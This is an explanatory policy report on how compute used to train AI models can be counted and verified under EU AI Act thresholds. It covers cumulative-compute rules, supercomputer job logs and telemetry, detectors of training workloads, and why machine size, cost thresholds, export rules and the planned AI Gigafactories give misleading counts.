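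A separate cost threshold is less useful when a public body gives the machine time away, because the developer has no invoice to report. Casper and colleagues also suggest reviewing the rules as often as every quarter or half-year, so a team that trains one model over three six-month grants might have to recalculate its earlier compute under new rules. Regulators could avoid this by letting a project keep the rules that applied when pre-training began, although that would delay closing any loophole.

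The next table compares the EU's two counts with the alternatives.

| Activity | EU narrow count | EU cumulative count | Erben and colleagues | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training that updates the final weights | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless only for safety |
| Generating private synthetic data | No | Yes | Not if other models could reuse it | Yes |
| Existing open weights from another developer | Unclear | Yes | Yes | No |
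| Training a private teacher model | No | No | No | Yes |
| Discarded experiments | No | No | No | Yes |
| Safety evaluations | No | No | No | No |

### Inclusion by default and the burden on partners

Erben and colleagues recommend including compute by default when it is used for a technique that isn't on any list. A developer would count the compute if the computation directly updates the final model's parameters or creates inputs that depend on the model's current state. They argue that regulators can't predict new training methods, so a rule based on named techniques would soon be out of date.

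Under this test, the compute used to generate ordinary synthetic data isn't counted, because another team could reuse the data. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that this fits poorly with the Act, whose recital lists synthetic data generation as part of cumulative compute. The test does count the compute a model uses to produce data for its own training. Their example is AlphaGo Zero, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, which learned from games against itself. Searching for each move took about 5.4×10^13 operations, about 540 times as many as the 10^11 or so used to train on that move. If one partner ran the games and another did the training, nearly all of the compute would be in the first partner's account.

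An engineer who has just run a job can answer the two questions in a few minutes, but they are much harder for a coordinator reconstructing the project two years later. By then, the grant may have ended and the person who ran the job may have left. Erben and colleagues also want a developer to estimate its compute by both the hardware and the architecture methods and combine the results, so each partner would have to keep details of its chips, utilisation, parameters and tokens. For combining the two estimates, the study recommends the geometric mean in the main text but the harmonic mean in the annex.

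To limit the burden, they would let developers skip detailed tracking of operations that together make up less than 20% of the total, unless the regulator asks for them. They consider this safe because compute thresholds are usually ten times apart, but it isn't safe near a threshold. In the worked example, the A100 grant and the synthetic data together make up about 8% of the total. A consortium that ignored them would count 9.5×10^24 operations and conclude that it had no duty to notify.

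The Commission's draft offered a smaller allowance, under which approximations were presumed valid if they changed the result by less than 5%. That would have covered the synthetic data but not the A100 grant. The final guidelines contain neither allowance. Their 30% margin is for uncertainty in an estimate, and a provider shouldn't assume that it also permits leaving out known work.

A coordinator can still decide which records to pursue first. Erben and colleagues estimate that supervised fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 405B (training on example answers) took about 1% as much compute as pre-training. For Tülu 405B, an open model built on Llama, later training on human-style preferences took about 5×10^20 operations, compared with 4×10^25 for the original Llama model. If a partner did only this kind of work, its records could be lost without affecting the result. Reinforcement learning for reasoning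 needs more care, since DeepSeek spent about 20% of R1's compute after pre-training.

Recording this information when a job runs takes partners much less effort than collecting it later. For each substantial job, a partner could record the model, the starting weights, the number of active parameters, the number of tokens processed and whether the project kept the result. With those five facts, a coordinator could calculate the compute for most language-model work without converting hours from different machines. If the counting rules changed, the coordinator could also recalculate the total without going back to every partner.

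## What can a supercomputing centre measure and check?

A coordinator needs job notes that its partners write, so it has to trust that the notes are accurate. Supercomputing centres keep separate records, mainly to share out machine time and find faults. A centre can use these to show how much time a project received and used, and sometimes how hard the chips worked, but the records don't identify the finished model.

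| Record | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Who asked for time, how much and for what purpose | What the team did afterwards |
| Award | The most hours the grant could provide | How many hours the team used |
| Scheduler log | How many GPUs each job reserved, and for how long | What the GPUs calculated |
| Hardware counters and power readings | How busy the chips were | Which model the job was for |
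| Final report | The team's own account of its work | Anything the team omits |

### The application and the award

EuroHPC applicants submit their information through an online form, and each call has its own review conditions. Even for Playground, the smallest company route, EuroHPC JU checks whether the applicant is eligible and the project is technically suitable.

An application is evidence of what a team intended, but a group that proposed to fine-tune an existing model may end up training a new one. The application is still useful because it records the applicant's name and stated purpose before any training starts.

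The size of an award limits how many operations a group can perform with it. Suppose a university group receives the largest AI for Science grant, 360,000 GPU-hours, on a machine with H100s. Even at the chips' peak 16-bit speed, the group could perform only 1.3×10^24 operations. The centre therefore knows that the grant can't provide 10^25 operations, although the group may have other grants or start from someone else's model. The centre can't tell from the award alone whether the group will pass 10^23.

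### What the job scheduler records

Once a project begins, its members submit jobs to a scheduler, a program that queues the jobs and assigns them to free nodes. *The MIT Supercloud Dataset* (Samsi, Weiss and colleagues, 2021) describes one centre's records in detail. The MIT SuperCloud is a research cluster whose GPU section has 224 nodes, each with two Nvidia V100 chips. Its scheduler, Slurm, keeps a database entry for every job. The entry includes the user, the nodes, the number of GPUs, the start and end times, any time suspended, and whether the job completed or failed.

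A job's GPU-hours are the number of GPUs multiplied by the running time, so a job on 512 GPUs that runs for 48 hours uses 24,576 GPU-hours. If the university group's jobs add up to 270,000 GPU-hours, the most operations they could have performed falls from 1.3×10^24 to 9.6×10^23.

The log is less helpful for finding out which jobs belonged to which model. Slurm stores a name and a working directory for each job, but users choose both, and a name like "test_final_2" may not identify the model. A long training run also appears as dozens of separate jobs. A job recorded as failed may still have contributed most of its training to the model if it saved a checkpoint before crashing.

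A centre can compare the log with the award to see how much of a grant a project used. There is little published evidence on the difference between the two. Training TildeOpen 30B and EuroLLM-22B apparently took only part of the compute that their awards could provide, but the teams may have used the remaining hours for experiments, failed runs or other models, so neither case shows how much time went unused.

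### From reserved hours to operations

To estimate the number of operations more accurately, a centre needs measurements from the chips. SuperCloud records the utilisation, memory use, power draw and data traffic of every GPU assigned to a job every 100 milliseconds. But its utilisation figure is misleading because it counts the time a chip was doing anything at all, not how many operations it performed.

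Other counters are more informative. *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data* (2025), a study of the American supercomputer Perlmutter, classifies jobs by the activity of the chips' floating-point units, including the tensor units, which perform the large matrix multiplications used in AI. Multiplying average tensor activity by the chip's peak speed and the running time gives an approximate number of operations.

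If the university group's average tensor activity was 30%, its 270,000 GPU-hours contained about 2.9×10^23 operations, less than a quarter of the ceiling set by the award. The centre needs to know the numerical precision to make this estimate, which includes recomputation and everything else the group ran. If 60% of the operations went into the released model, the model's total would be 1.7×10^23, but the centre would have to ask the group for that percentage.

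At SuperCloud's rate, a 90-day run on 4,096 GPUs would produce about 320 billion readings for each quantity measured. One reading a minute would cut this to about 530 million. Less frequent readings may be enough to count operations, since *Analyzing GPU Utilization in HPC Workloads* (Sencan, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) found that most jobs on the large systems studied used their GPUs fairly evenly over time. It also found low GPU memory use in many jobs, so a centre shouldn't treat the amount of memory in use as a sign of how much a job is calculating.

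Power readings offer another check. *Extracting Practical, Actionable Energy Insights from Supercomputer Telemetry and Logs* (Cornelius, Cross and colleagues, 2025) combines measurements with system logs to study GPU power use on the Polaris supercomputer. Erben and colleagues suggest that a regulator could estimate hardware hours from the energy used in training, convert these to operations, and compare the result with the provider's figure. Energy is a better check on hours than on operations, because operations per unit of energy vary with the chip, the precision and the software.

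A centre can notice some errors without special counters by comparing a provider's reported compute with the scheduler log. Suppose a provider reports 2×10^24 operations for a model and the log shows 4 million H100-hours. At full speed those hours would provide 1.4×10^25 operations, so the provider's figure implies a utilisation of 14%. There may be a good explanation, such as many discarded experiments, but the utilisation is low enough to justify asking the provider about it. An implied utilisation above 100% would mean that the provider had made a mistake or that some of the training took place elsewhere.

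Erben and colleagues would treat two estimates that differ more than tenfold as evidence of non-compliance. That test would catch a serious misstatement, but it is far too coarse to check whether a figure is within the Commission's 30% margin.

### The final report

AI Factory users commit to submitting a report after their allocation ends, according to EuroHPC JU, and the Playground call includes a template for it. The team writes the report itself, so it isn't independent evidence. But it is the best opportunity to connect machine time to a model, because the team knows what each job was for and writes the report after finishing the work.

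EuroHPC could use the template to ask for the name of each model trained, its starting weights, its parameter and token counts, and the share of GPU-hours used for it. The hosting centre could then compare the hours with its scheduler log. Answering would take the team little time and would give the coordinator of a larger project a dated record from each grant.

The report would come too late to replace monitoring during training. A model can cross a threshold months before the allocation ends, and the provider has only two weeks to notify the Commission. Some allocations also end before the model is finished, and their reports can include only a running total.

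### Can measurements reveal what a job was doing?

Researchers have tried to identify jobs from the kinds of measurements that centres already collect. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, used 3,430 labelled SuperCloud jobs that trained 26 types of neural network. For each GPU, they took about a minute of readings from seven sensors, including utilisation, memory, temperature and power. They trained classifiers on 80% of the samples and tested them on identifying the type of network in the other 20%.

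The most accurate method was a random forest, which combines many decision trees. The team reduced each sample to 28 numbers describing how the seven readings varied together. The method was right 93% of the time on samples from the middle of a job but only 82% of the time on samples from the first minute, perhaps because loading data looks much the same for every network.

The result is less useful for compute thresholds than it sounds. All the labelled jobs were deep learning, so the experiment couldn't test whether a classifier can tell AI from a climate simulation. The networks were also small by current standards; the language models were BERT and a reduced version of it. Tang and colleagues don't say whether they kept all the GPUs from one job together when they split the data into training and test sets. If readings from the same job appeared in both sets, the test was easier than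 identifying a new job would be.

A later experiment by Rahman and Tajdari (2026), reported in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, did include simulation, with 65 scientific-computing runs in the test set. Using one reading a second, they distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy and wrongly flagged about 3% of the non-training samples. The whole dataset came from about 117 GPU-hours, a tiny fraction of a supercomputer's monthly work. If the error rate were the same for whole jobs, a centre with 100,000 non-training jobs a year would have about 3,000 false alarms to investigate. It could avoid most of them by checking only large jobs.

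Faster measurements may help, but they need extra equipment. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single H200 and took ten million readings a second. From five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads, their classifier separated training, inference (running a finished model) and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models it hadn't seen. Training stood out mainly because of the step that updates the parameters, when the chip spends much of its time moving data and draws less power. It isn't clear that the result extends to other chips, and fitting a probe to every GPU in a supercomputer would be a large job.

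A meter for the whole building would be much easier to install. In each step of a large training run, the chips calculate and then exchange results, so their power use rises and falls about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a method that tracks this rhythm as it drifts. On simulated data, the method detected at least 96% of training runs, with a 1% false-alarm rate, from five minutes of readings taken at least twice a second.

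Kimpson and colleagues simulated a facility quite unlike a shared supercomputer. One job accounts for 90% of the peak power of its AI work, whereas the Apertus run used at most 38% of the GPUs on Alps. Their method also detects a regular rhythm, whatever causes it, and many physics simulations alternate between calculation and communication as AI training does. They compared training with inference, so their detection rate doesn't show how well the method would pick out training among simulations.

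Together, the experiments suggest that a centre could usually distinguish ordinary AI training from ordinary simulation if it had good readings from each GPU. None tested this on the full mix of jobs at a production supercomputer. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also warns that training and inference could become harder to distinguish as their designs converge.

Even a perfect training detector would give the wrong total for the European thresholds. The 10^25 threshold counts some inference, such as generating private synthetic data, and leaves out some training, such as discarded experiments. Two runs of the same network also produce much the same readings, so the readings don't show which one the team will eventually release.

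### What carries over from cloud companies

Most proposals for outside checks on training compute concern commercial cloud companies, which rent machines to AI developers. Erben and colleagues describe how these companies could tell a regulator what type of work a customer did and how large it was. The simplest clue to the type is the hardware, because a customer who rents tens of thousands of chips on a fast network for long enough has probably trained a large model. The company could estimate the size by applying the hardware formula to the rental period, or more closely by using activity data such as traffic between chips. Erben and colleagues note that both methods give only an upper bound on the size of a training run.

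Public centres can report a job's size at least as well, because their schedulers already record every job. The hardware is a much weaker clue that a job is AI training, because supercomputers are built with fast networks and thousands of chips, and a large job may be modelling the atmosphere. But a public centre also has an application stating the project's purpose, and the centre's staff may have helped set up the code.

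Erben and colleagues also discuss know-your-customer checks, which banks use against money laundering. A cloud company would have to identify any customer with access to more than a certain amount of compute, and might also record who owns the customer and why it wants the compute. Public centres already do part of this. EuroHPC JU checks eligibility before granting time, and reviewers of larger proposals also see what the time is for. The main gaps are who owns the applicant and what other compute it uses. A start-up can be eligible and honest about its project without mentioning that its parent company is training the same model in a commercial cloud.

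Location is less of a problem when checking public machines. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that around 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so checks on cloud companies would need foreign cooperation or EU enforcement abroad. EuroHPC's machines are in Europe and it publishes their size, so a regulator wouldn't need to find them using satellite images or chip-sales records, two of the methods Erben and colleagues consider for undeclared clusters.

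The most promising idea to carry over is voluntary proof of compliance. Because the legal basis for compulsory access to cloud records is doubtful, Erben and colleagues suggest encouraging developers to request the records and use them to show that they have complied. A hosting centre could issue a similar statement to any project that asked for one, listing the GPU-hours used on each type of chip, the dates and, if available, the average tensor activity. The developer would add which jobs belonged to which model.

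Such a statement would be strongest as evidence that a project stayed below a threshold, although a centre cannot certify what the project did on other machines. A company that used a full Fast Lane grant of 50,000 H100-hours could have performed at most 1.8×10^23 operations at 16 bits, so its statement would show that the grant contributed less than 2% of the 10^25 threshold. For the lower threshold of 10^23, the statement would also need a measure of utilisation, because the maximum is above that threshold.

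### Flagging large awards before training

Before training starts, a centre could also flag awards large enough to take a model near a threshold. Erben and colleagues compare six points at which a developer might notify the regulator, from planning the infrastructure to finishing the training run. They prefer the point at which the developer commits resources to pre-training, because the developer has then settled the model's design and can estimate its compute with confidence, but hasn't yet used most of that compute. They estimate that this point comes between a few days and four weeks before training starts.

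A company makes that commitment internally, and outsiders can't easily tell when. On a public machine, the award letter gives a date for it. But the group may still be choosing a design when the letter arrives, so EuroHPC or the hosting centre would need to ask for an updated estimate before the main run.

The award size that triggers a flag matters a great deal. If EuroHPC flagged only awards that could provide 10^25 operations at 60% utilisation, it would miss the largest company grant on MareNostrum 5, which comes to 9.9×10^24 operations. It would also miss both grants in the previous section's worked example, where the finished model passed 10^25 because it was built on a large open model.

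A trigger at a tenth of the threshold, or 10^24 operations, would work better. At 60% utilisation, that takes about 470,000 H100-hours or 1.5 million A100-hours. Both grants in the worked example would reach that level, the first only just. The largest AI for Science grant, at 360,000 hours, would fall below it. The trigger would therefore never flag most academic groups and small companies.

The same approach makes little sense for the 10^23 threshold. Reaching it takes only 47,000 H100-hours at 60% utilisation, so EuroHPC would have to flag every AI for Science grant on those machines. A standard notice to all AI projects, explaining the threshold and how to estimate compute, would be as useful and take less work.

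For a flagged award, the reviewer could ask whether the project will train or modify a model, which weights it will start from, and what other compute it expects to use. If the answers suggest that the total could reach 10^25 operations, the provider could supply the evidence that Erben and colleagues recommend for a notification: the number and type of chips, the expected utilisation and precision, the dataset size, and the shortest and longest likely training times. The technical assessment would be a good place to collect this information.

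Flags would miss some cases, such as a team that starts from a model trained with 9.95×10^24 operations and crosses the threshold with a Fast Lane grant. EuroHPC could catch this by asking every applicant about the starting model, as long as its developers had published how much compute they used. Teams also expand their plans, as the Apertus team did, so the centre would need to repeat the calculation whenever it renewed or enlarged a grant.

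After a flag, the provider would still have to decide whether to notify, because some flagged projects will use their hours on dozens of small experiments and never come near the threshold.

### Joining records across centres

Flagging awards individually doesn't show the total compute of a project that holds several smaller ones. To add them up, someone has to recognise that awards on different machines belong to the same project. This would be easier with a common identity system, in which each user has one account that works at every centre. EuroHPC has commissioned a Federation Platform that is intended to give users a single login for its machines. It is unconfirmed how much of the platform is in service and whether it will combine job records or only identities.

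The American ACCESS programme already has one useful feature of such a system, because it needs a central account of each exchange of credits for machine time. Its accounts wouldn't cover INCITE time, which the Department of Energy awards separately.

Europe has a similar gap within individual machines, because a group could have both a EuroHPC grant and a national grant on the same supercomputer. The hosting centre would have job records for both grants, but a federation limited to EuroHPC awards would include only the EuroHPC records. It would also leave out time on commercial clouds.

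Even complete usage records would identify people rather than models. One researcher may work on three models, and a consortium's model may involve fifty researchers with separate user accounts. The partners could agree on an identifier for each model and attach it to every job for that model. Slurm already has an optional label for this, called a workload characterisation key. If each centre reported the total GPU-hours for a given label, the coordinator could add them up without seeing individual jobs.

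The label's reliability would depend on the people using it. Teams often don't know which experiment will become the final model, so they would have to correct some labels later. Even so, a total that needs a few corrections is much easier to check than thousands of unlabelled jobs.

### Confidentiality, staff time and legal powers

Job records contain personal data because they show who worked on what and when. Samsi and colleagues removed some fields from the SuperCloud logs before publishing them and anonymised others, including the user and job numbers. That is a sensible way to release data for research, but if each centre replaced the same person's name with a different number, nobody could use those numbers to join the person's records across centres.

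If a classifier can distinguish 26 types of network using a minute of chip readings, a company could also reasonably worry about sharing those readings with anyone else. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research in which attackers used similar physical signals to recover a network's design and even its weights. A centre could reduce the risk by keeping the detailed readings to itself and sharing only each project's total GPU-hours by type of chip and its average activity.

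The staff time needed depends on how many projects a person has to review. EuroHPC awarded time to 2,334 projects in about four years. One extra hour of review for each would have taken nearly 600 hours a year, roughly a third of a full-time job. Software could do the arithmetic for flags with almost no staff time, leaving staff to deal with the few large awards. Investigating alarms from a classifier would take far longer, because someone would have to contact each team and find out what its job was doing.

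Centres also collect these data for a different purpose. Weakley, Michael and colleagues explain in *Monitoring and characterizing GPU usage* that Indiana University tracks its GPUs to judge how efficiently people use them and to plan future systems. A missing week of readings is an inconvenience for that work, but a provider trying to prove that its model stayed below 10^25 operations would need complete records, kept throughout the model's development.

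The biggest obstacle to compulsory checks is legal. The Commission can demand documents from the provider of a model, but a hosting centre that only supplies machine time probably isn't a provider. Erben and colleagues think it is unclear whether the AI Act lets regulators obtain cloud companies' data or require identity checks. Public centres have no obvious duty to report their users, and a centre that volunteered confidential records could breach its agreements with those users.

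EuroHPC could deal with part of this through its conditions of access. Users already agree to submit a final report, and they could also agree to label large training jobs, answer questions about flagged awards and let the centre confirm their GPU-hours to the AI Office. Countries would have to add similar terms to their own grants, or the centre would have usable records for only half of the machine's time.

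## Why do machine size, cost and location mislead?

A regulator that can't get job records from a hosting centre might turn to facts that are easier to obtain. Operators usually publish a supercomputer's size, computing time has a market price, and the machine's location is known. American legislators and officials have tried using size, cost and location to replace or supplement counts of a model's operations. These measures work reasonably well when a company trains its own models on its own chips, but they can mislead when applied to a shared machine, which has many users, often doesn't bill them, and sometimes has owners in several countries.

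### Machine size

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set reporting rules for machines as well as models. Anyone who acquired, built or owned a large computing cluster had to tell the federal government its location and computing power. Until the Commerce Department wrote its own definition, the rule covered machines in a single data centre, linked by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical capacity above 10^20 operations per second for AI training. The rule lapsed when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

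The 10^20 figure makes sense next to the order's threshold for models, 10^26 operations. A cluster with that capacity would reach 10^26 in a million seconds at full speed, or just under 12 days, and in 29 days at 40% utilisation. The rule therefore covered clusters that could train a reportable model in about a month. It also gave the government early warning, because a company has to build a cluster before training on it, and a data centre of that size is hard to hide.

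JUPITER, the German machine at Jülich, shows how the rule would have worked on a public supercomputer. EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) for the AI Gigafactories treat it as the most powerful existing AI Factory and put its capacity at around 24,000 H100-equivalents. Its chips are GH200s, which have the same 16-bit peak as the H100:

24,000 × 989×10^12 ≈ 2.4×10^19 FLOP/s

JUPITER's computing speed is less than a quarter of the order's limit of 10^20 operations per second, so nobody would have had to report it under an American-style rule. Counting 8-bit operations would double the figure but still leave it below the limit. Yet at 40% utilisation the whole machine could reach 10^25 operations in 12 days and 10^26 in about four months.

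The next table gives the same calculation for two other shared machines and for a project that has 1% of each machine for a year.

| Machine | GPUs | Whole machine to 10^25 | Whole machine to 10^26 | 1% of the machine for a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JUPITER | about 24,000 (H100-equivalents) | 12 days | 122 days | 3.0×10^24 |
| Alps | 10,752 GH200s | 27 days | 272 days | 1.3×10^24 |
| Leonardo | 13,824 A100s | 67 days | 671 days | 5.4×10^23 |

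A project with 1% of JUPITER has about 240 chips, or 2.1 million GPU-hours over the year. If it spends them all on one model, it reaches thirty times the lower European threshold but less than a third of 10^25 operations. Reaching 10^25 would take about 3.3 years at that rate, or about 3.3% of the machine for one year. With a hundred such projects, JUPITER would perform 3×10^26 operations in a year, three times the threshold in California and New York, but none of the models would be classed as having systemic risk based on that year's compute.

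Lowering the limit doesn't solve the problem. The order's limit for clusters was a millionth of its threshold for models, so the equivalent for a 10^25 threshold would be 10^19 operations per second. JUPITER and Alps exceed that, but Leonardo doesn't, even though it could also train a systemic-risk model if one project had the whole machine for ten weeks. For the 10^23 threshold, the limit would be 10^17 operations per second, or about 100 H100s. Almost any centre that does serious AI work has that many, so a register of machines above the limit would do little more than list those centres.

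The rule also required whoever held the cluster to report it. When a company trains on its own chips, the holder is the developer. On a public machine, the holder would usually be the hosting centre, which could truthfully report the machine's size every year without the government learning anything about the models trained on it.

Capacity is more useful for ruling out large training runs. Even at peak 16-bit speed, a machine with fewer than about 320 H100s can't perform 10^25 operations in a year, and one with fewer than about 3,200 can't perform 10^26. A regulator looking for a single run of either size could ignore machines too small to complete it. But it couldn't assume that every model trained on those machines falls below the threshold, because a team may have started from someone else's weights or used a second machine.

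### Thresholds in dollars

SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, combined a compute threshold with a cost threshold. For its first two years, it would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. It would also have covered some fine-tuned versions of those models, if the fine-tuning used at least 3×10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. The cost threshold was meant to reassure smaller developers that the law would not cover them even if 10^26 operations became cheap.

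The bill valued the compute at the average market price of cloud computing when training started, as reasonably assessed by the developer, regardless of what the developer had paid. The spending test in the first version of New York's RAISE Act used a similar method, with American cloud prices.

Using a market price is the right choice for public machines because it gives free computing time a value. But the New York wording defined compute cost as the cost incurred to pay for the final training run, calculated at market prices, so a university with a free allocation could say that it had incurred no cost. A legislator who wants free time to count would do better to refer to the market value of the compute used, whoever paid for it.

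Suppose a consortium trains a model with 10 million H100-hours on a public machine. It gets 8 million hours free and buys the other 2 million at a subsidised price of $1 an hour. If the market price is $2.50 (an assumption for this example, not a quotation), the figures are:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Invoices | 2 million × $1 | $2 million |
| Market value | 10 million × $2.50 | $25 million |
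| Operations at 40% utilisation | 10 million H100-hours | 1.4×10^25 |

The market value of the compute is more than twelve times the invoiced amount. Even that value is only a quarter of the $100 million limit, although the model is over the European systemic-risk threshold.

The valuation also depends on factors that don't affect the model. If the consortium's software ran at 32% utilisation, as in the Apertus run, the same number of operations would take 12.5 million hours and have a market value of $31 million. A less efficient team would therefore look like a bigger developer. The choice of price matters even more, since short-term rental usually costs more than a long contract, and "reasonably assessed" gives the developer some freedom to choose between them. A hosting centre could also supply its own cost of running the machine, but that isn't a market price.

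Cloud prices change too. At $2.50 an hour, 10^26 operations cost about $176 million on H100s at 40% utilisation, so a model of that size would have met both of SB 1047's tests. Once the price fell below about $1.42, the same model would have cost less than $100 million and the law would no longer have covered it. This was partly intended, but it means that the result of a cost test depends on the chip market as well as the size of the model. If a project trains one model over several grants, a price fixed at the start of training could be badly out of date by the last grant.

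### Machines with owners and users in different countries

The EU's compute thresholds apply to any model placed on the EU market, wherever the provider trained it. Export controls do depend on a machine's location. A government might also use location to estimate who can train large models, but it is a poor guide for EuroHPC's machines.

About ten countries, including Norway and Switzerland, which are outside the EU, paid for LUMI together with EuroHPC. The machine is in Finland, but the Latvian company Tilde trained its model on it. EuroHPC has 37 participating states, according to *High-Performance Computing* (2026), a March slide deck. Researchers and companies in those states can apply for time on machines abroad. Counting only the chips in Latvia would therefore greatly underestimate what a Latvian company can train.

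Recent EU legislation further weakens the link between a machine's location and its users. Under *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026), a country can buy a national supercomputer without EuroHPC's money, obtain a EuroHPC seal for it, and make some of its time available to EuroHPC. Countries can also lend EuroHPC uncommitted time from their own shares of AI Factories and, later, gigafactories, mainly for start-ups and small companies. A start-up in one country could therefore win a European grant of computing time that belongs to another country's government, on a machine in that other country.

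### The AI Diffusion Rule

The United States came close to imposing country-by-country limits on AI chip exports in January 2025, when the Commerce Department issued its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. The rule left 18 close allies almost unrestricted and kept a near-ban on exports to China, Russia and other countries under arms embargoes. Most other countries could import up to the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s by the end of 2027, although companies that met security conditions could apply to import more.

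The national limit was 790 million in "total processing performance", which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it scores about 15,800. The score is about the same at 8-bit precision, because 8-bit operations run twice as fast but have half as many bits. This makes it a better measure than a plain count of operations per second, which doubles when the manufacturer quotes the 8-bit figure.

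The national limit was awkward for EuroHPC, whose members share machines, because it applied to only some of them. Spain, Italy, Finland, Germany, France and Sweden, which host or will host EuroHPC's larger systems, were among the 18 exempt allies. Slovenia, Czechia, Bulgaria, Portugal, Luxembourg and Greece also host or will host EuroHPC systems, but they were subject to the limit. So was Latvia, though the limit wouldn't have stopped Tilde from using chips in Finland.

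The rule also considered where a buyer was headquartered. EuroHPC is headquartered in Luxembourg, so it is unclear whether a machine it bought for Spain would have been treated as an ally's. The Commerce Department could presumably have resolved this with a licence, but its officials plainly did not have jointly owned machines in mind.

A buyer could import the equivalent of about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence, and these chips didn't count towards the national limit. The Biden administration said most orders would qualify for this exemption, especially those from universities, medical institutions and research organisations.

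The exemption allowed a lot of compute. A university using 1,700 H100s to train a single model at 40% utilisation would reach 10^25 operations in under six months. An order that American officials described as small was therefore big enough to train a model with systemic risk under European law. The national limit didn't tightly constrain a single model either, since one developer with all 50,000 H100s could reach 10^26 operations in about two months.

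Shared centres would have fared worse under the rule than single buyers. Switzerland was subject to the limit, and a machine the size of Alps, with 10,752 GPUs, would have been more than six times the annual exemption and used over a fifth of the national allowance. Divided equally among 200 projects, those GPUs come to about 54 each. Because the rule measured the size of the order, a public centre buying for hundreds of small users would have needed a licence, while a company buying 1,700 chips for one model would not.

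Alps was already running, and no centre had to test the rule. In May 2025, two days before most of the rule's requirements were due to apply, the Commerce Department announced plans to rescind it.

### AI Gigafactories

Europe's planned AI Gigafactories will make it harder to say which machines are public. An industry-led consortium will build and operate each site, and public bodies will buy part of the computing time instead of owning the machine.

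The reason is cost. The Council of the EU's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173 as regards EuroHPC* (2025), a November draft, concludes that such large investments need a more market-driven approach. By the time of the tender, the estimated cost per site had risen from €3–5 billion to at least €4–5 billion. The Union can spend at most 17% of the capital cost of a site's computing equipment on access time, and participating countries must at least match its contribution. The consortium pays for the building and running the site.

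EuroHPC JU has divided the tender into two lots, and the sites can start well below the 100,000 chips in earlier plans.

| | Lot 1 | Lot 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of projects | 4 | 3 |
| First phase, minimum | 25,000 H100-equivalents | 40,000 |
| Second phase, minimum | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| EU money per project, first phase | €100 million | €200 million |
| EU money per project, second phase | up to €400 million | up to €800 million |
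| Whole site to 10^26 at 40% utilisation, first phase | 117 days | 73 days |
| Whole site to 10^26 at 40% utilisation, second phase | 39 days | 29 days |

Only the first phase has firm funding. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) contrasts the headline investment of €30 billion with a firm EU commitment of about €1 billion. The rest of the EU's contribution depends on its next long-term budget.

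By a rough calculation, only a small share of a site's capacity may be public. Under Lot 1, the Union and the host country would together spend at least €200 million on access in the first phase, over five years. At an assumed €2.50 per GPU-hour, that buys 80 million hours, about 7% of what 25,000 chips provide in that time. Half of those hours must go to ready-made AI services, such as access to models the site already hosts. The other half, for users who develop and train models, comes to 8 million hours a year, or 1.1×10^25 operations at 40% utilisation. The whole site could perform about 27 times as many in a year. A regulator who estimated publicly funded training from the size of the site would therefore be counting mostly capacity used by private customers.

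Those customers may include large cloud companies, which can run their part of the site and sell services to their own users. One site could then serve a university group with a public grant, a start-up paying the consortium for time, and another start-up renting from a cloud company that rents from the consortium. A team could also combine a public grant with purchased hours on the same chips. For compute accounting, it therefore makes more sense to ask whether each allocation is public than whether the whole machine is.

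EuroHPC JU expects public jobs to run alongside commercial ones. For exceptionally heavy work, such as training a large foundation model, a consortium is only required to use its best efforts to provide the necessary chips as a single block. A public project therefore can't assume that it will get the whole site for a month, even if the site could train its model in that time.

Some of the tender's conditions could help a regulator. Each site must screen its users, including the customers of any cloud company that rents part of it, and a public governance body will monitor what types of user have access. But the conditions are meant to protect European security and autonomy, and they don't require a count of operations for each model. Operating data, including logs and telemetry, must stay in the EU and under the law of a member state. That removes one obstacle to inspection, but cloud companies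 and other large customers can have their own arrangements for the services they run.

Unlike free grants, the gigafactories will also produce invoices for publicly funded time, but these won't accurately measure the cost of compute. Bidders must offer an hourly price for each type of chip. EuroHPC JU will pay the price of a managed development platform even when a user wants only the bare hardware, which raises the price of a GPU-hour above that of raw compute. It also expects a large discount for buying in bulk over several years, which lowers the price. Anyone applying a cost threshold would still need a separate market price.

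Location also becomes less clear, because one gigafactory can have sites in several countries. In an example from the tender, a project with 75,000 chips in one member state and 50,000 in another qualifies as a single large gigafactory. If the chips ran at the H100's 16-bit peak, the two sites together could perform 1.24×10^20 operations per second, which is above the limit in Biden's order. But the order counted only machines in the same data centre, and neither site exceeds the limit alone. Countries without a site can also buy time, so several governments may hold hours on one machine.

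No gigafactory exists yet. EuroHPC opened the call for tenders on 30 July 2026, and 18 member states had joined the procurement, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost*. Bids were due on 12 November. In October, EuroHPC postponed the deadline to 3 December after receiving no bids, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). It then moved the Lot 1 deadline to 4 February 2027 to give governments time to complete their budget procedures, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026).

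That notice, updated on 5 November, still gives 3 December for Lot 2. El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* reports a further extension to 30 December, with award decisions expected in early 2027. Consortia will have up to 18 months after signing their contracts to begin operations, so the first sites may not open until the second half of 2028.

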